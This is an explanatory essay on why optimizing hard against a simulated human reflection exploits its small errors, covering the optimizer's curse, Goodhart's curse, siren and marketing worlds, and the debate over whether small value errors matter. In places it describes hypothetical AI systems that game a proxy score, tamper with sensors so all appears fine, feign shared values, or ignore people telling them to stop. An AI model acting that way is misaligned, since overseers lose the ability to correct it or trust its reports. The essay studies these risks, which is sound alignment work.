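# How optimization exploits small errors in simulated human reflection

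## Simulated human reflection and two ways to use its verdicts

A simulated reflection is a computation meant to reproduce what a person or group would conclude after thinking longer, knowing more and reasoning better. Some researchers in AI alignment, the field concerned with making AI systems pursue what people actually want, have proposed using such a computation to define an AI's goal. The designers would write down a procedure for working out what is good, instead of stating it directly, and the AI would act on the procedure's output or its best guess at it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls the general approach indirect normativity. The Effective Altruism Forum's wiki entry *Indirect normativity* gives the example of a goal defined by what a rational agent would value under idealized conditions.

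Any such computation will contain errors. Someone who only consults the simulation, as they would an adviser, may never notice them. It is much less clear what happens when a powerful AI uses the simulation's verdicts as the objective to maximize, and people who have worked on the question disagree.

### Why define a goal indirectly

Eliezer Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, introduced the idea with a man named Fred who wants a diamond that is in one of two boxes. Fred asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Someone who knows this and gives him box A has respected his decision but has not helped him. Yudkowsky uses "volition" for the sense in which Fred wanted box B all along. Extrapolating Fred's volition is trivial here because he lacks only one fact. It is no longer trivial if Fred is a hunter-gatherer who has never heard of computers and is asked what the code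 of a benevolent AI should look like. He would need years of education, and he would have to answer moral questions that he does not yet know how to ask.

Yudkowsky raises two objections to the alternative of giving the AI a short list of principles. First, human psychology contains hundreds of drives, and a list of ten leaves out the rest. An AI that pursued only those ten might keep people from harm at the cost of their liberty. Second, the people who write the list may be wrong. Moral opinion has changed a great deal in two centuries, and later generations may see some ordinary practice of today as people now see slavery. Unlike a fixed list, a goal defined by reflection allows for such changes, at least in theory, because the computation reproduces people's changes of mind.

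### Two designs

In Yudkowsky's proposal, the AI would work out what all of humanity would wish if we "knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were" and had matured together for longer, and it would act where those wishes converge. Convergence depends on how strong and settled preferences are, as well as how many people hold them, so a strong, settled preference of 10% of people might outweigh a weak and confused one of 60%. Yudkowsky also names three ways an extrapolation can become unreliable: spread (unpredictability), muddle (self-contradiction) and distance (the difficulty of explaining the result to the person it started from). When spread and muddle grow too large, the AI must leave the problem pending, call a programmer or shut down rather than guess. He considers adding a Last Judge, a person who looks at the predicted outcome before the AI is irrevocably set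 in motion and answers only yes or no.

He calls all this an initial dynamic, a starting point whose main purpose is to find out what humanity would want to replace it with. He therefore thinks the programmers' first version only needs to be satisfactory.

Yudkowsky left the extrapolation itself as "something complicated". In *A formalization of indirect normativity*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano (2012) tried to define it exactly. He claimed that the result was, to his knowledge, the first precise goal that does not obviously lead to terrible consequences when an AI pursues it without caveats, but he did not consider it an adequate solution to the problem of controlling AI.

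The design combines a mathematical model of one person's brain with a hypothetical environment. Christiano later describes the model, in an online thread about the post called *What is paul-boxing?*, as the simplest one that fits the person's observed inputs and outputs. In the environment, the modelled person has a computer with no limit on speed or memory, and may spend centuries on the question. The person can use the computer to create pleasant surroundings, run copies of themselves as colleagues, or simulate other people and whole societies. The final output determines the utility function, which scores outcomes and which the AI then tries to maximize. The output can be just a single number, which the AI tries to make as large as possible.

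The AI does not have to run this computation. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* (2023), a blog post critical of the proposal, compares it to defining n as the number of primes below 2^(2^100). The definition is exact, but no computer will ever count them. Mathematicians can still approximate n without counting, and Christiano hoped that an AI could likewise reason about what the reflection would probably conclude. For instance, it could be fairly sure that centuries of thought would not lead to recommending torture.

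Critics soon found a weakness in this hope. Suppose the designers replace the brain data in the definition with a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint that one can reverse only by trying every possible input. The goal is mathematically the same, since an unlimited computer can try them all. But a real AI with only that definition to work from could no longer infer that torture is bad. An exact definition therefore doesn't guarantee that anyone can make a good estimate of what it defines.

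The blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2026) argues for a related approach in *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, which is to pass most high-stakes decisions to well-tested AIs whose own values shift as they consider moral arguments. In that proposal, the AI itself reflects, without simulating a human.

### Where the errors come from

The model of the person will be inexact, because any workable model leaves things out. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* argues that each omission is a hidden moral choice. For example, one reason to leave out hunger is that it makes people less charitable and worse at analysis, but the capacity to go hungry also underlies sympathy with those who do. The fitting procedure may also pick out the wrong thing. In *Hazards for formal specifications*, Christiano (2011) raised the possibility that the shortest program that reproduces someone's behaviour might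 be a description of the whole universe, which would teach us nothing about that person in particular.

Christiano worries less about small errors. In *What is paul-boxing?* he argues that the fragility of minds makes a person easier to specify, because a slightly wrong model soon makes bad predictions and observation rules it out. That seems right for observed behaviour, but it is less reassuring about how the model will behave after three centuries beside an unlimited computer, because there are no observations to compare it with.

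The artificial environment is itself a source of error, because nobody's moral sense formed in such a place. Isolation may cause resentment or illness. A person who finds a computer without limits will soon conclude that the situation is hypothetical, and may then start to care differently about hypothetical people. A commenter discussing *25 min talk on metaethical ai with questions from stuart* worries more broadly that people's actual moral views seem to depend heavily on their surroundings, especially on the status games they play there. If so, a strange environment may give the simulated person new values instead of showing the designers the old ones more clearly.

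Deliberators can also lack knowledge. A simulated Fred who never learns what is in the boxes will keep recommending box A. Christiano's essay *Indirect decision theory* holds that the deliberators only need to be as wise as the AI they guide, because a consequence the AI cannot foresee could not have affected its choice anyway. The risk is therefore that the AI foresees a consequence the deliberators miss, so their verdict does not account for it.

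Long deliberation makes a person's wishes drift. *Objections to Coherent Extrapolated Volition* contrasts a hunter-gatherer who hopes to become chief with a computer scientist who wants to know whether a large random board in Conway's Game of Life, a simple grid simulation, would end up empty. The hunter-gatherer could not even form the scientist's wish. Some change of this kind is growth, which is the reason for simulating reflection, but it is hard to say in advance where growth ends and drift begins. Small early decisions may also send the process down quite different paths.

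A later essay by Christiano, *Implementing our considered judgment*, gives an exact condition for when to stop reflecting. Let J be a function that answers questions, and let R[J] be the answers a person gives after thinking for a few days while able to consult J. If R[J] = J, further reflection leaves the person's views unchanged, and J reflects their considered judgement. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that at least one such J exists if answers can be randomized. It does not guarantee that there is only one, or that a view that has stopped changing is a good one.

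Finally, the AI has to predict a process that it cannot run. Yudkowsky argues that no amount of computing power would make it possible to simulate people perfectly, because quantum events send their lives in different directions. He expects predictions about populations to be safer than predictions about individuals. For example, an AI might be 99% confident that between 78% and 82% of people would agree with some proposition on full extrapolation. He also warns that designers may forbid simulations so detailed that they would be conscious people. Such a ban could bias the predictions systematically, or block them on particular moral questions, such as what makes a simulation conscious.

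### Definition error and estimation error

Three letters help to keep these errors apart. V is what people truly value on ideal reflection. T is the formal target: the reflection as the designers actually defined it, flaws included. U is the AI's current estimate of T. For any option x,

U(x) − V(x) = [U(x) − T(x)] + [T(x) − V(x)].

The first bracket is the estimation error, which shrinks as the AI learns more. The second is the definition error, which remains no matter how well the AI estimates T.

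Suppose a woman's will leaves money for whatever her grandson chooses at eighteen, by which she means something he will still be glad of at forty. If the executor guesses that he wants a piano when he actually wants a motorcycle, that is an estimation error, and the executor can correct it by asking him. Now suppose the executor buys the motorcycle, but at forty the grandson wishes he had spent the money on university. This is a definition error, because the executor followed the instruction but the instruction did not match what the grandmother meant. Asking the grandson again at eighteen would not have corrected it.

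The same flaw can count as a definition error or an estimation error, depending on how the designers frame the goal. Christiano's 2012 design includes the brain model in the definition, so an inaccuracy in the model is a definition error, and an AI that pursues T has no reason to correct it. Yudkowsky would have the AI approximate what people would think if someone really gave them the knowledge and the time, which he wants to treat as a question of simple fact. A poor brain model is then only a poor estimate, which a better-informed AI would replace. The definition errors in his design are in other places, such as the choice of what counts as knowing more or as being the person one wished to be.

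In *Indirect decision theory* Christiano applies the definition to single actions instead of whole worlds. T(a) is how good he would judge action a to be after idealized reflection, U(a) is the expected value of T(a) given what the AI knows, and the AI takes the action with the largest U(a). He expects an AI to behave sensibly while it is still unsure what the reflection would conclude. The AI becomes less uncertain as it learns, but it can be certain about T even when T differs from V.

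### The city and its panel

A hypothetical city government has a simulated panel made up of models of a few dozen residents. The models deliberate for what seems to them like a century, then rate any plan for the city's future from 0 to 100. Their ratings are good but not perfect.

Passive use means asking the simulation about options that were chosen without regard to its verdicts. The city's planning department has drawn up three plans for ordinary reasons: a tram network, a flood barrier with a park behind it, and a programme of cheap housing. City officials ask the panel to rate all three, and they consider the ratings alongside other advice.

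Optimized use means searching many options for the one the simulation rates highest, then acting on it. For example, a machine generates millions of plans, most of which no planner would have considered. It obtains or predicts the panel's rating of each plan and carries out the one rated highest.

Suppose the panel has a blind spot containing one in a million possible plans, which it rates far above their true value. The chance that any of the officials' three plans falls in it is about three in a million, so they could consult the panel for their whole careers without encountering the error. Now suppose a machine uses the same panel to rate five million plans drawn at random from the same pool. On average, five will come from the blind spot, and the chance that none will is below 1%. If the panel rates those plans above every sound one, the machine will almost certainly build one of them,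 even though the panel's average accuracy hasn't changed.

The two uses differ in how hard someone has selected for favorable verdicts, which the number of plans doesn't fully capture. If a consultant had written the three plans after studying which features the panel tends to reward, the consultant would already have done much of the searching. Officials who adopt the best-rated of three plans written without that knowledge are also optimizing, though only slightly.

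The figures above are invented, and much depends on them. There are five broad views on whether errors that hardly matter to the officials become serious once the machine is searching, and on what its designers should do if so. The views differ partly over whether the machine could influence the simulated residents themselves.

One view is that a strong search tends to find the simulation's errors, partly because of the optimizer's curse, in which the option with the highest estimate tends to be one the estimator has overrated. Others reply that small errors do little harm, at least if very large ones are rare enough or the search can't reach them. A more hopeful view is that reflection can correct its own errors. Yudkowsky's tolerance for an imperfect initial dynamic fits this view, as does Christiano's remark in *What is paul-boxing?* that an instruction such as doing whatever people want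 is a much less fragile target than a direct description of values. Others would keep the panel but restrain the machine, by limiting its search or making it cautious. Yudkowsky leans this way too when he guesses that the extrapolation should satisfice, settling for good-enough emergency measures and leaving the rest to people. The last view is that the whole arrangement is wrong, because an agent should care about the city and should not aim at the panel's verdicts at all.

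## The view that optimization finds the simulation's errors

The machine in the city example built a bad plan because it had millions of plans to choose from. Nobody designed that plan to fool the panel, and the panel was as accurate as before. The alignment researchers Yudkowsky, Stuart Armstrong, David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant have made most of the arguments for expecting such results in general. They argue that a strong search for high ratings also selects for overestimates, so errors that are rare among ordinary options become common among those it selects.

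### The optimizer's curse

The simplest version of the argument comes from decision analysis, the study of how to choose between options of uncertain value. Smith and Winkler (2006) showed in *The Optimizer's Curse* that someone who chooses the option with the highest estimated value should expect to be disappointed, even if every estimate is unbiased, meaning right on average. The selection itself causes this, because an option is more likely to be chosen if its estimate happens to be too high.

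The proof is short. Let U(x) be the estimate for option x and V(x) its true value, so that U(x) − V(x) is the whole error, whatever its source. Let x* be the option with the highest estimate, and b the option that is really best. Then, writing E for the average over all the ways the errors could fall,

E[U(x*)] ≥ E[U(b)] = V(b) ≥ E[V(x*)].

The first step holds because no option has a higher estimate than x*. The equality holds because the estimate for b is right on average, and the last step holds because no option is better than b. So on average, the chosen option's estimate is at least as high as its value. The two are equal only if the best option always gets the highest estimate.

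In Smith and Winkler's basic example, three options are each worth zero, and the estimate of each option's value has a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so someone who picks the option with the highest estimate overestimates its value by 0.85 on average. Someone who picks an option without looking at the estimates has an expected error of zero.

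The disappointment shrinks when one option is clearly better than the rest, though more slowly than the original article reported. Tim Nieman, a consultant, pointed out a mistake in the article's simulation, and Smith and Winkler (2007) published corrected figures. If the true values of the three options lie one standard deviation apart, the expected disappointment is 0.54, not 0.22 as first reported, and the best option gets the highest estimate 73% of the time. If they lie three standard deviations apart, the expected disappointment falls to 0.07.

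The overestimate grows with the number of options. If the panel rates N equally good plans with the same kind of error, the expected overestimate of the winner is about 1.5 standard deviations at N = 10, 3.2 at N = 1,000 and 4.9 at N = 1,000,000. If officials pick a plan without regard to the ratings, the expected overestimate is zero however many plans there are. DasGupta, Lahiri and Stoyanov (2014), in *Sharp Fixed n Bounds and Asymptotic Expansions*, calculate an average maximum of 6.09 for a billion draws, so the growth is slow, and going from a million plans to a billion adds little more than one standard deviation.

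The curse also does no damage in this example, because all the plans are equally good. The city loses nothing by building the top-rated one, though its officials are too optimistic about it. Even when the plans differ in value, choosing the top-rated one is still the best policy if the panel rates all of them equally reliably and its errors are normally distributed. Showing that optimization causes harm as well as disappointment therefore requires more than the curse.

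### When some ratings are much less reliable than others

Optimization can find errors even when every estimate is unbiased, if some estimates are noisier than others. In *Goodhart's Curse*, an article on Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment, Yudkowsky gives an example with unbiased estimates of the value of ten actions. Five actions are worth 10 each, and their estimates have a standard deviation of 2. The other five are worth −20 each, and their estimates have a standard deviation of 100.

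The best estimate among the five good plans will usually be about 12. A bad plan will beat that if its error exceeds about 32, which is less than a third of a standard deviation. With five bad plans, the chance that at least one does so is about 90%. The top-rated plan therefore has an expected true value of about −17, although its rating averages about 99. A plan picked at random from the ten has an expected true value of −5.

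How much harm the ratings do depends on the number of plans, even though their quality stays the same:

| Plans of each kind | Chance that a bad plan gets the top rating | Expected true value of the top-rated plan |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 38% | −1.5 |
| 2 | 61% | −8.4 |
| 5 | 90% | −17 |
| 50 | over 99.9% | −20 |

A random pick is worth −5 on average in every row. Following the ratings is better than picking at random when there is one plan of each kind, but worse when there are two of each. With fifty of each, following the ratings almost always leads to a bad plan.

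Smith and Winkler propose a Bayesian remedy, which combines each rating with what the designers knew beforehand. It moves each rating towards the value of the average plan, and moves less reliable ratings further. This works well here if the designers know how reliable each rating is. The average plan in the example is worth −5, and the plans' true values have a standard deviation of 15. Under the usual formula, a rating of 100 from the unreliable group shrinks to about −3, while a rating of 12 from the reliable group stays near 12, so the good plan now ranks first.

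Yudkowsky objects that the remedy works only if the designers understand their own errors correctly. Suppose they mistakenly group one of the wildly misjudged plans with the reliable ones. The correction then lowers its rating only from 100 to 98, and it beats every other plan. The correction removes the overestimates that the designers anticipated, so a wide enough search will tend to select a plan whose error they failed to anticipate.

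He lists four conditions, any of which would let someone reason well about a very large set of options. The designers could have a good prior idea of how valuable options are and know how much the estimates vary. They could have very precise estimates. The errors could be mostly shared, raising or lowering all options together without changing their ranking. Or the best options could be ahead of the rest by more than the uncertainty in the estimates. A simulated reflection might well meet the third condition in part. For example, if the simulated residents are all a little too cheerful, they overrate every plan, and the best plan still ranks first.

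### How much error each use can tolerate

The curse described so far comes from errors spread over all the plans. A blind spot instead concentrates the errors in a few plans, which makes the two uses of a simulation differ more.

Suppose again that the city's panel has a blind spot covering one plan in a million, but that the officials and the machine both use the panel more heavily. If officials ask it a thousand questions over the years, about plans that people wrote without regard to its verdicts, they have about a 0.1% chance of hitting the blind spot. A machine that draws ten million plans independently from the same pool has only about a one in 22,000 chance of missing it.

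If the risk of meeting a blind spot is to stay below 1%, blind spots can affect at most one plan in 100,000 for the officials with their thousand questions, and one in a billion for the machine. The permissible frequency is inversely proportional to the size of the search.

That makes ordinary testing inadequate. To be 95% confident that blind spots are rarer than one in a billion, testers would have to check about three billion randomly chosen plans, know the true value of each, and find no failures. A test of a thousand plans could reassure the officials about their own use of the panel, but the machine's designers would learn almost nothing from it.

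The consequences also differ. An unlucky official receives one misleading opinion among a thousand and weighs it against other advice, whereas the machine carries out the one plan the panel misjudged and rejects 9,999,999 others, most of which the panel judged correctly.

A plan in a blind spot will be chosen only if it is rated higher than every sound plan. If ratings of sound plans follow a normal distribution, the highest of ten million ratings will have a median of about 5.3 standard deviations above the average, based on figures from DasGupta and colleagues. A blind spot that raises a plan's rating by three standard deviations would usually leave it below the highest-rated sound plan, while one that raises it by eight would nearly always put it above. The argument therefore depends on how large the errors in the blind spot are, as well as on whether a blind spot exists.

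The number of plans an optimizer considers can overstate or understate how much it searches. Ten million small variations on one tram network explore far less than ten million independent plans. But an optimizer can also start from one plan and repeatedly make whichever change raises the predicted rating most, a method known as gradient ascent. In the Arbital article, Yudkowsky points out that this too is a selection from an enormous set of possibilities. If some changes raise the predicted rating only because the prediction is wrong, the search follows that error and may reach, in a few thousand steps, a blind spot that random sampling would take billions of draws to find.

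### Goodhart's curse

Yudkowsky coined the term Goodhart's curse for the combination of the optimizer's curse and Goodhart's law. The law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is usually stated as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." For example, IBM once paid programmers by the line of code, which made the number of lines an even worse measure of their productivity.

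In the usual examples of Goodhart's law, people respond to the target, as when programmers pad their code or accountants rearrange a balance sheet until it meets the definition of a capital reserve. Goodhart's curse is the claim that a powerful agent looking for large values of U will tend to find cases where U is far above V, since those are among the cases where U is large. This doesn't require anyone to respond to the target. Yudkowsky compares the agent to a genie that finds the loophole in every wish. The genie need not know what the wisher wanted, or want to frustrate it.

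He expects the problem to get worse as AI systems become more capable, because a stronger system searches a larger space and can find and exploit smaller flaws. If so, good behaviour by a weak system is poor evidence that a strong one will behave well. A city could use a modest planning program with the panel for ten years, get only sensible proposals, and first encounter one of the panel's blind spots in the week after upgrading the program.

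### Four ways in which the link breaks

In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) say a Goodhart effect occurs when the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy (stand-in measure) collapses under optimization. They distinguish four mechanisms, which often occur together. All four can arise with a simulated reflection.

Regressional Goodhart is a more general form of the optimizer's curse. The proxy equals the goal plus random noise, so selecting for a high proxy also selects for high noise. The random numbers that drive the simulation might slightly affect the simulated residents' verdicts, for example by determining who speaks first or who sleeps badly. Suppose this noise and the true values of plans are both normally distributed with the same variance. A plan that the panel rates four points above the mean then has an expected true value only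 two points above the mean. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this effect unavoidable with any inexact measure. It is also comparatively mild, since the plan with the higher rating still has the higher expected value.

Extremal Goodhart occurs when selection pushes a system into a region where the old relationship between proxy and goal no longer holds. One cause is a model that is too simple. Suppose designers fit their models of residents to a period when the city held between zero and five street festivals a year, and the fitted models give s points to s festivals. The true value is s − s²/100. At five festivals, the models are too high by a quarter of a point, an error too small to notice. At a hundred, they give 100 points to a programme that is worth nothing. At two hundred, they give 200 points to a programme whose true value is −200 and which residents would badly want to stop. Because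 the score keeps rising with the number of festivals, choosing the plan with the highest score favours plans where the omitted term, s²/100, is large.

The other cause is a change of regime, where a different process takes over beyond some limit. Manheim and Garrabrant use the example of a gauge that reads too low in winds stronger than it was designed for. Simulated residents might likewise read plans of up to a thousand pages carefully, but vote on longer ones by the quality of the summary. Testing only on shorter plans would not reveal this change.

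A geometric example from Garrabrant shows how a search can help for a while and then do harm. Each plan has a rating U and a true value V, both measured relative to the average plan. They follow a normal distribution with a correlation of 0.9, except that no feasible plan lies outside the circle U² + V² < r². As the search reaches higher ratings, true value at first rises too, to roughly 0.9 times the rating. This line meets the circle at a rating of about 0.74r, where the typical plan is worth about 0.67r. Beyond that point, the circle limits V to at most √(r² − U²), which falls to zero as U approaches r. The highest-rated plan is therefore no better than an average one, which no one could have predicted from the correlation among ordinary plans.

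Another mechanism, causal Goodhart, depends on someone intervening in the system. The simulated residents may judge a future city partly by how its inhabitants answer satisfaction surveys. This makes sense in ordinary cities, where satisfied people give satisfied answers. But a plan that pays people for good answers raises the rating without raising satisfaction. Manheim and Garrabrant call this metric manipulation and give the example of a teacher who changes the grades. They stress that it requires no uncertainty or misunderstanding. The residents' models could be completely right about what survey answers usually indicate, and the plan would still make the answers misleading by changing them directly.

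In adversarial Goodhart, another agent exploits the selection for its own ends. Suppose a property developer learns that the simulated residents overrate any plan with a waterfront promenade. He submits only plans that combine a promenade with a large profit for him. When the city selects for high ratings, it also selects for his profit. The city could also create an adversary by paying consultants according to the ratings their plans receive. Manheim and Garrabrant compare such incentives to the story of a reward for dead cobras in colonial India, which supposedly led people to breed cobras.

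The extremal variant seems the most serious of the four for the choice between passive and optimized use. Statisticians know how to correct for noise, and designers can try to keep developers away from the panel. But a search for the highest possible rating leads to unusual plans, on which nobody has been able to check the simulation. Nobody has observed people reflecting for centuries either, so the simulation may already be in an extreme region before the search begins.

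### Siren worlds and marketing worlds

Armstrong developed a thought experiment with Christiano's 2012 proposal in mind. It begins with a malicious but tightly confined AI that can only design future worlds and show them to human inspectors. If the inspectors approve a world, it comes about exactly as designed. The AI can therefore do harm only through its choice of which worlds to show.

He thinks that would be enough. The AI would design what he calls a siren world, which looks irresistible and conceals terrible things. At first it might seem strange and a little frightening, with hints of something deeper, so that the inspectors feel they are learning about their own values as they explore it. Each doubt they raise would lead to another satisfying discovery. The suffering would be somewhere they do not look, at a level of complexity that human minds cannot follow. The inspectors' criteria,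 including all their tests and follow-up questions, are far simpler than a whole future universe, so a superintelligent designer can hide things in the detail those criteria don't cover.

Armstrong then drops the malicious AI from the argument, since it served only to show that siren worlds are possible. If a malicious AI could design a siren world, that world is one of the possible worlds, and it would pass the same inspection however the inspectors came across it. An unrestricted search through all possible worlds for the one that best satisfies the inspectors would therefore include it.

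An AI tasked with producing the world that inspectors would rate highest can construct candidates feature by feature, so it doesn't have to go through all possible worlds one by one, which no machine could do. The AI isn't trying to hide anything, but if some arrangement raises the rating and has a dreadful side effect that the inspectors would miss, the rating gives the AI no reason to leave that arrangement out.

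Armstrong considers the objection that genuinely good worlds should be much more common than siren worlds among those that pass inspection. Being happy may be easier than pretending to be happy while suffering in secret, and a siren world needs both its horrors and a large apparatus to hide them. He accepts that a search might therefore be more likely to end in a good world.

That is why Armstrong introduces marketing worlds, where everything serves to impress the inspectors and no horrors need be concealed. People in a good world don't spend their days assuring a hypothetical observer that they are happy, and some of them are in a bad mood. Armstrong imagines two superintelligences competing for the highest score on a scale they both know. One looks after happy, independent people whom it does not coerce. The other has human-like puppets that will do and appear to feel whatever it chooses,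 and it will almost certainly score higher. Many of the worlds that would pass inspection may be good, but the highest-scoring ones are unlikely to be.

More checking does not obviously solve this. If the inspectors apply a summary score, then an automated audit and finally a personal visit, the search selects for worlds that do well on all three. In the city, the winning plan might put half its budget into well-kept façades along the inspectors' route. A new check helps to the extent that it makes it harder for a world to seem good without being good. Armstrong gives no general reason why a check could never do this.

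Christiano replied that his original design used brute-force search only to find formal descriptions of physics and of human brains, not to find good worlds. He also saw no clear reason why the process that searches should be more powerful than the process that evaluates, if both belong to the same hypothetical reflection. This second point matters more because the siren world depends on its designer managing more complexity than the inspectors can examine. Deliberators with a computer of unlimited speed might examine every part of a proposed world and find any concealed suffering. But they would still judge what they found with imperfectly simulated minds, so the reply weakens the argument from hidden detail more than the argument from flaws in the simulated people themselves.

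### Why better estimation leaves part of the problem

Even a sufficiently intelligent AI might not correct all these mistakes. If it understands that U is only an estimate, it will keep improving it. Yudkowsky says that designers would obviously want this, and that learning would tend to remove the estimation error. But the search can still exploit the definition error, in places where T is above V.

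His example is an AI whose designers define human values by reference to human brains. At first the AI knows little about brains, so it is unsure what its target is. Human behaviour is evidence about brains, so the AI pays attention when people tell it not to kill the cat. Later it scans a brain in complete detail, which resolves its uncertainty. But the definition is flawed, and ranks giving people heroin highest because that is what their brains want most. People now shout at the AI to stop, but their shouting tells it nothing new about its target. The AI's uncertainty had kept it away from the flaw, and learning removed that protection.

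Better estimation can thus make the outcome worse. For example, an AI might have to choose between two plans. Plan A has a true value of 70, and the reflection as defined would also score it 70. Plan B has a true value of 10, but a flaw in the definition leads the reflection to score it 90. The AI estimates both scores with independent normal errors and picks the plan with the higher estimate. If the errors have a standard deviation of 40, it picks plan B about 64% of the time, and the expected true value of its choice is about 32. If the standard deviation is 10, it picks B about 92% of the time, and the expected value falls to about 15. With no error, it always picks B and gets 10.

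This depends on the flaw affecting the top-ranked plan. Many flaws in a definition concern plans that would never rank first, and if the plan that the simulated reflection ranked highest were a good one, better estimates would bring the AI closer to it. The example shows only that intelligence does not help with an error in the definition, since the AI has made no mistake by the definition it was given.

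One response is to define the target better, for instance by telling the AI to treat everything, including T, as evidence about V. Yudkowsky replies that the designers would then have to specify what counts as evidence about V, and any mistake in that specification would be a new definition error. He is sceptical of relying on the AI's moral uncertainty for similar reasons. His reply doesn't prove that each new specification will contain a mistake that matters, but it does mean that making the target more indirect only changes what the designers have to get right.

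### When the curse applies

Yudkowsky acknowledged in the same article that nobody had convincingly stated the exact conditions for Goodhart's curse. He gave a counterexample, credited to Garrabrant, in which true value and rating follow a two-dimensional normal distribution with a positive correlation, this time without a circle around it. The plan with the highest rating is then the best choice available, and probably a very good one. Its true value will fall somewhat short of its rating, but searching through more plans won't make the chosen plan bad.

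Yudkowsky contrasts this with an AI that maximizes smiles as a proxy for happiness. It would do best by filling space with microscopic smiling faces, which contain no happiness. Maximizing real human happiness, however, would also produce more smiles than usual. He takes this asymmetry only as a hint about the missing condition. The curse seems to require a proxy with many peaks, where the truly good one is high but others are higher.

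Later work fills part of the gap. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove that the effect of optimizing a measure depends heavily on how common very large discrepancies between the measure and the goal are. The philosopher Sven Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization*, studies a different problem, one that arises without random error. He starts from a model by the computer scientists Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, in which true value depends on several features of the world and the proxy depends on only some of them. More of any feature is better, but each uses limited resources. As optimization pushes the proxy toward its maximum, it drives every omitted feature to its lowest possible level, because the resources that feature uses could go to features the proxy includes.

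Neth illustrates this with happiness x and beauty y. True value is x + y, neither can be negative, and resources limit the world to 2^x + 2^y ≤ 20. The best feasible state has about 3.32 of each, for a true value of 6.64. An optimizer that maximizes only happiness reaches 4.25 of it and no beauty, for a true value of 4.25.

Whether that counts as harm depends on where the world started. The optimizer has made things considerably worse if the world started with 3 of each, worth 6, but slightly better if it started with 2 of each, worth 4. Neth's condition for harm, which he calls Actual Balance, is that the present world has some of an omitted feature and is better than any feasible world with the minimum of that feature. He finds this plausible for most things people value, although his results describe only where optimization ends up, not how soon things start to go wrong.

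The model fits some simulated reflections better than others. A reflection that works as its designers intend would take account of beauty, since the people in it care about beauty. It would omit whatever its designers left out of the simulated people or their surroundings, such as the capacity to go hungry. If simulated residents who have never been hungry give no weight to food reserves, the highest-rated plan will keep none, however carefully the residents deliberate about everything else. That is a loss for a city that already has full granaries, but the plan may still be an improvement for one that has always lived from harvest to harvest.

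## The view that small errors cost little, and when that holds

The granary plan failed because the simulated residents gave food reserves no weight at all. If they had given them slightly too little weight, the city would probably have kept slightly too little grain. Katja Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, expects errors of this milder kind from systems trained on large amounts of human data, and doubts that they would ruin the future. (X-risk, or existential risk, means human extinction or something comparably bad.)

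### How close is close enough

Grace points out that two people would probably still have somewhat different values after unlimited reflection, and that one person might reach different conclusions depending on how the reflection went. Human values therefore cover a range, and a future decided by an AI whose values fall within that range is no worse in expectation than one decided by some other human. To predict disaster, one would have to show that an AI's values are too far off, not just imperfect, and nobody knows how far that is.

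This lowers the standard for a simulated reflection. If the real Fred could end up with any of several moral views after three centuries of thought, a simulated Fred who ends up with one of them has made no serious mistake.

*Argument for AI x-risk from variance in human values*, from AI Impacts, quotes a passage that gives a reason to doubt that small errors do little harm: similar value systems can "decorrelate hard" when pushed to extremes. Classical utilitarians, who want as much happiness and as little suffering as possible, have a lot in common with negative utilitarians, who care only about reducing suffering. But with unlimited power, classical utilitarians would fill the universe with bliss, while negative utilitarians would prefer it empty. So even values within the human range may lead to very different futures. Grace anticipates this objection and replies that anyone who believes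 it should worry about which humans decide the future, whether or not AI is involved.

She also expects a trained AI's values to be close to human values, and to get closer with more data. Her main exception is an AI that only pretends to share the values it was trained on. She adds that she cannot describe a small difference that would be catastrophic. An AI might have a slightly different concept of justice, or value satisfaction a little more relative to joy than it should, but neither sounds disastrous.

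There is a simple proof for one version of her claim. Suppose the panel's rating U of every possible plan is within ε of the plan's true value V. Let x* be the top-rated plan and b the best one. Then

V(x*) ≥ U(x*) − ε ≥ U(b) − ε ≥ V(b) − 2ε.

If the panel is never off by more than two points, the machine's choice is at most four points worse than the best plan, no matter how many plans it searches. Jenner and Treutlein (2022), in *Response to Katja Grace's AI x-risk counterarguments*, accept this, but they expect a different kind of error. A learned objective may be nearly perfect in situations people understand and completely wrong in a few others. Their example is an AI that tampers with the sensors people use to check on it, so that everything appears fine. An objective learned from human approval could be right about almost everything else and still give this outcome a high score. The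 four-point limit would not apply, even though the average error would be tiny, because it depends on the size of the largest error.

### Typical faces and the highest-scoring face

Yudkowsky argues that human value is fragile because leaving out a single component can ruin the result. An AI that knew everything about human values except boredom might repeat one perfect moment forever. Grace replies that this shows only what happens when a component drops to zero. By the same reasoning, she says, human faces are fragile, since a face without a nose looks badly wrong. A child drawing from memory might forget the nose, but image generators trained on photographs hardly ever do, even though nobody gave them an exact specification of a face. On a website that shows generated portraits, Grace once saw a face made of neon green goo, but almost all the others looked normal. She thinks that if AI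 learns values as well as it has learned faces, it might act on her values better than she does.

Jenner and Treutlein answer that producing a typical face is a different task from finding the image with the highest face score. Some image systems train two networks together, a generator that produces pictures and a discriminator that judges whether a picture looks real. The generator's pictures look like faces, but a search for the image that the discriminator rates as most face-like produces something that is not a face. Both networks learned from the same photographs, and the discriminator is accurate on ordinary pictures, but the search leads to pictures unlike any it was trained on.

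A system trained on good city plans could likewise produce similar plans, and the panel could rate them sensibly. The designers still wouldn't know what the plan with the highest possible rating would look like. Jenner and Treutlein add that imitation cannot easily go beyond its examples. Designers who want a better city than people have ever planned have no examples of one to train on, so they will be tempted to search for a high score instead.

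The face example shows that a system can learn a complicated human concept without anyone writing it down, which many people once doubted. It also gives designers a reason to generate typical good plans when such plans are enough, but it provides little support for maximizing a learned score.

### Language models as judges

In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023), Matthew Barnett argues that Yudkowsky and others at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) used to think it would be hard to specify a function that tells good outcomes from bad ones about as reliably as an ordinary person. GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 language model, already came close to doing this. Anyone could describe an outcome to it, ask whether it was good, and usually get a reasonable answer. Barnett distinguishes this from merely understanding human values, because an AI that understood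 them might still lie or stay silent when asked about them. He concludes that alignment is probably somewhat easier than these researchers thought, though he does not claim that GPT-4 cares about human values.

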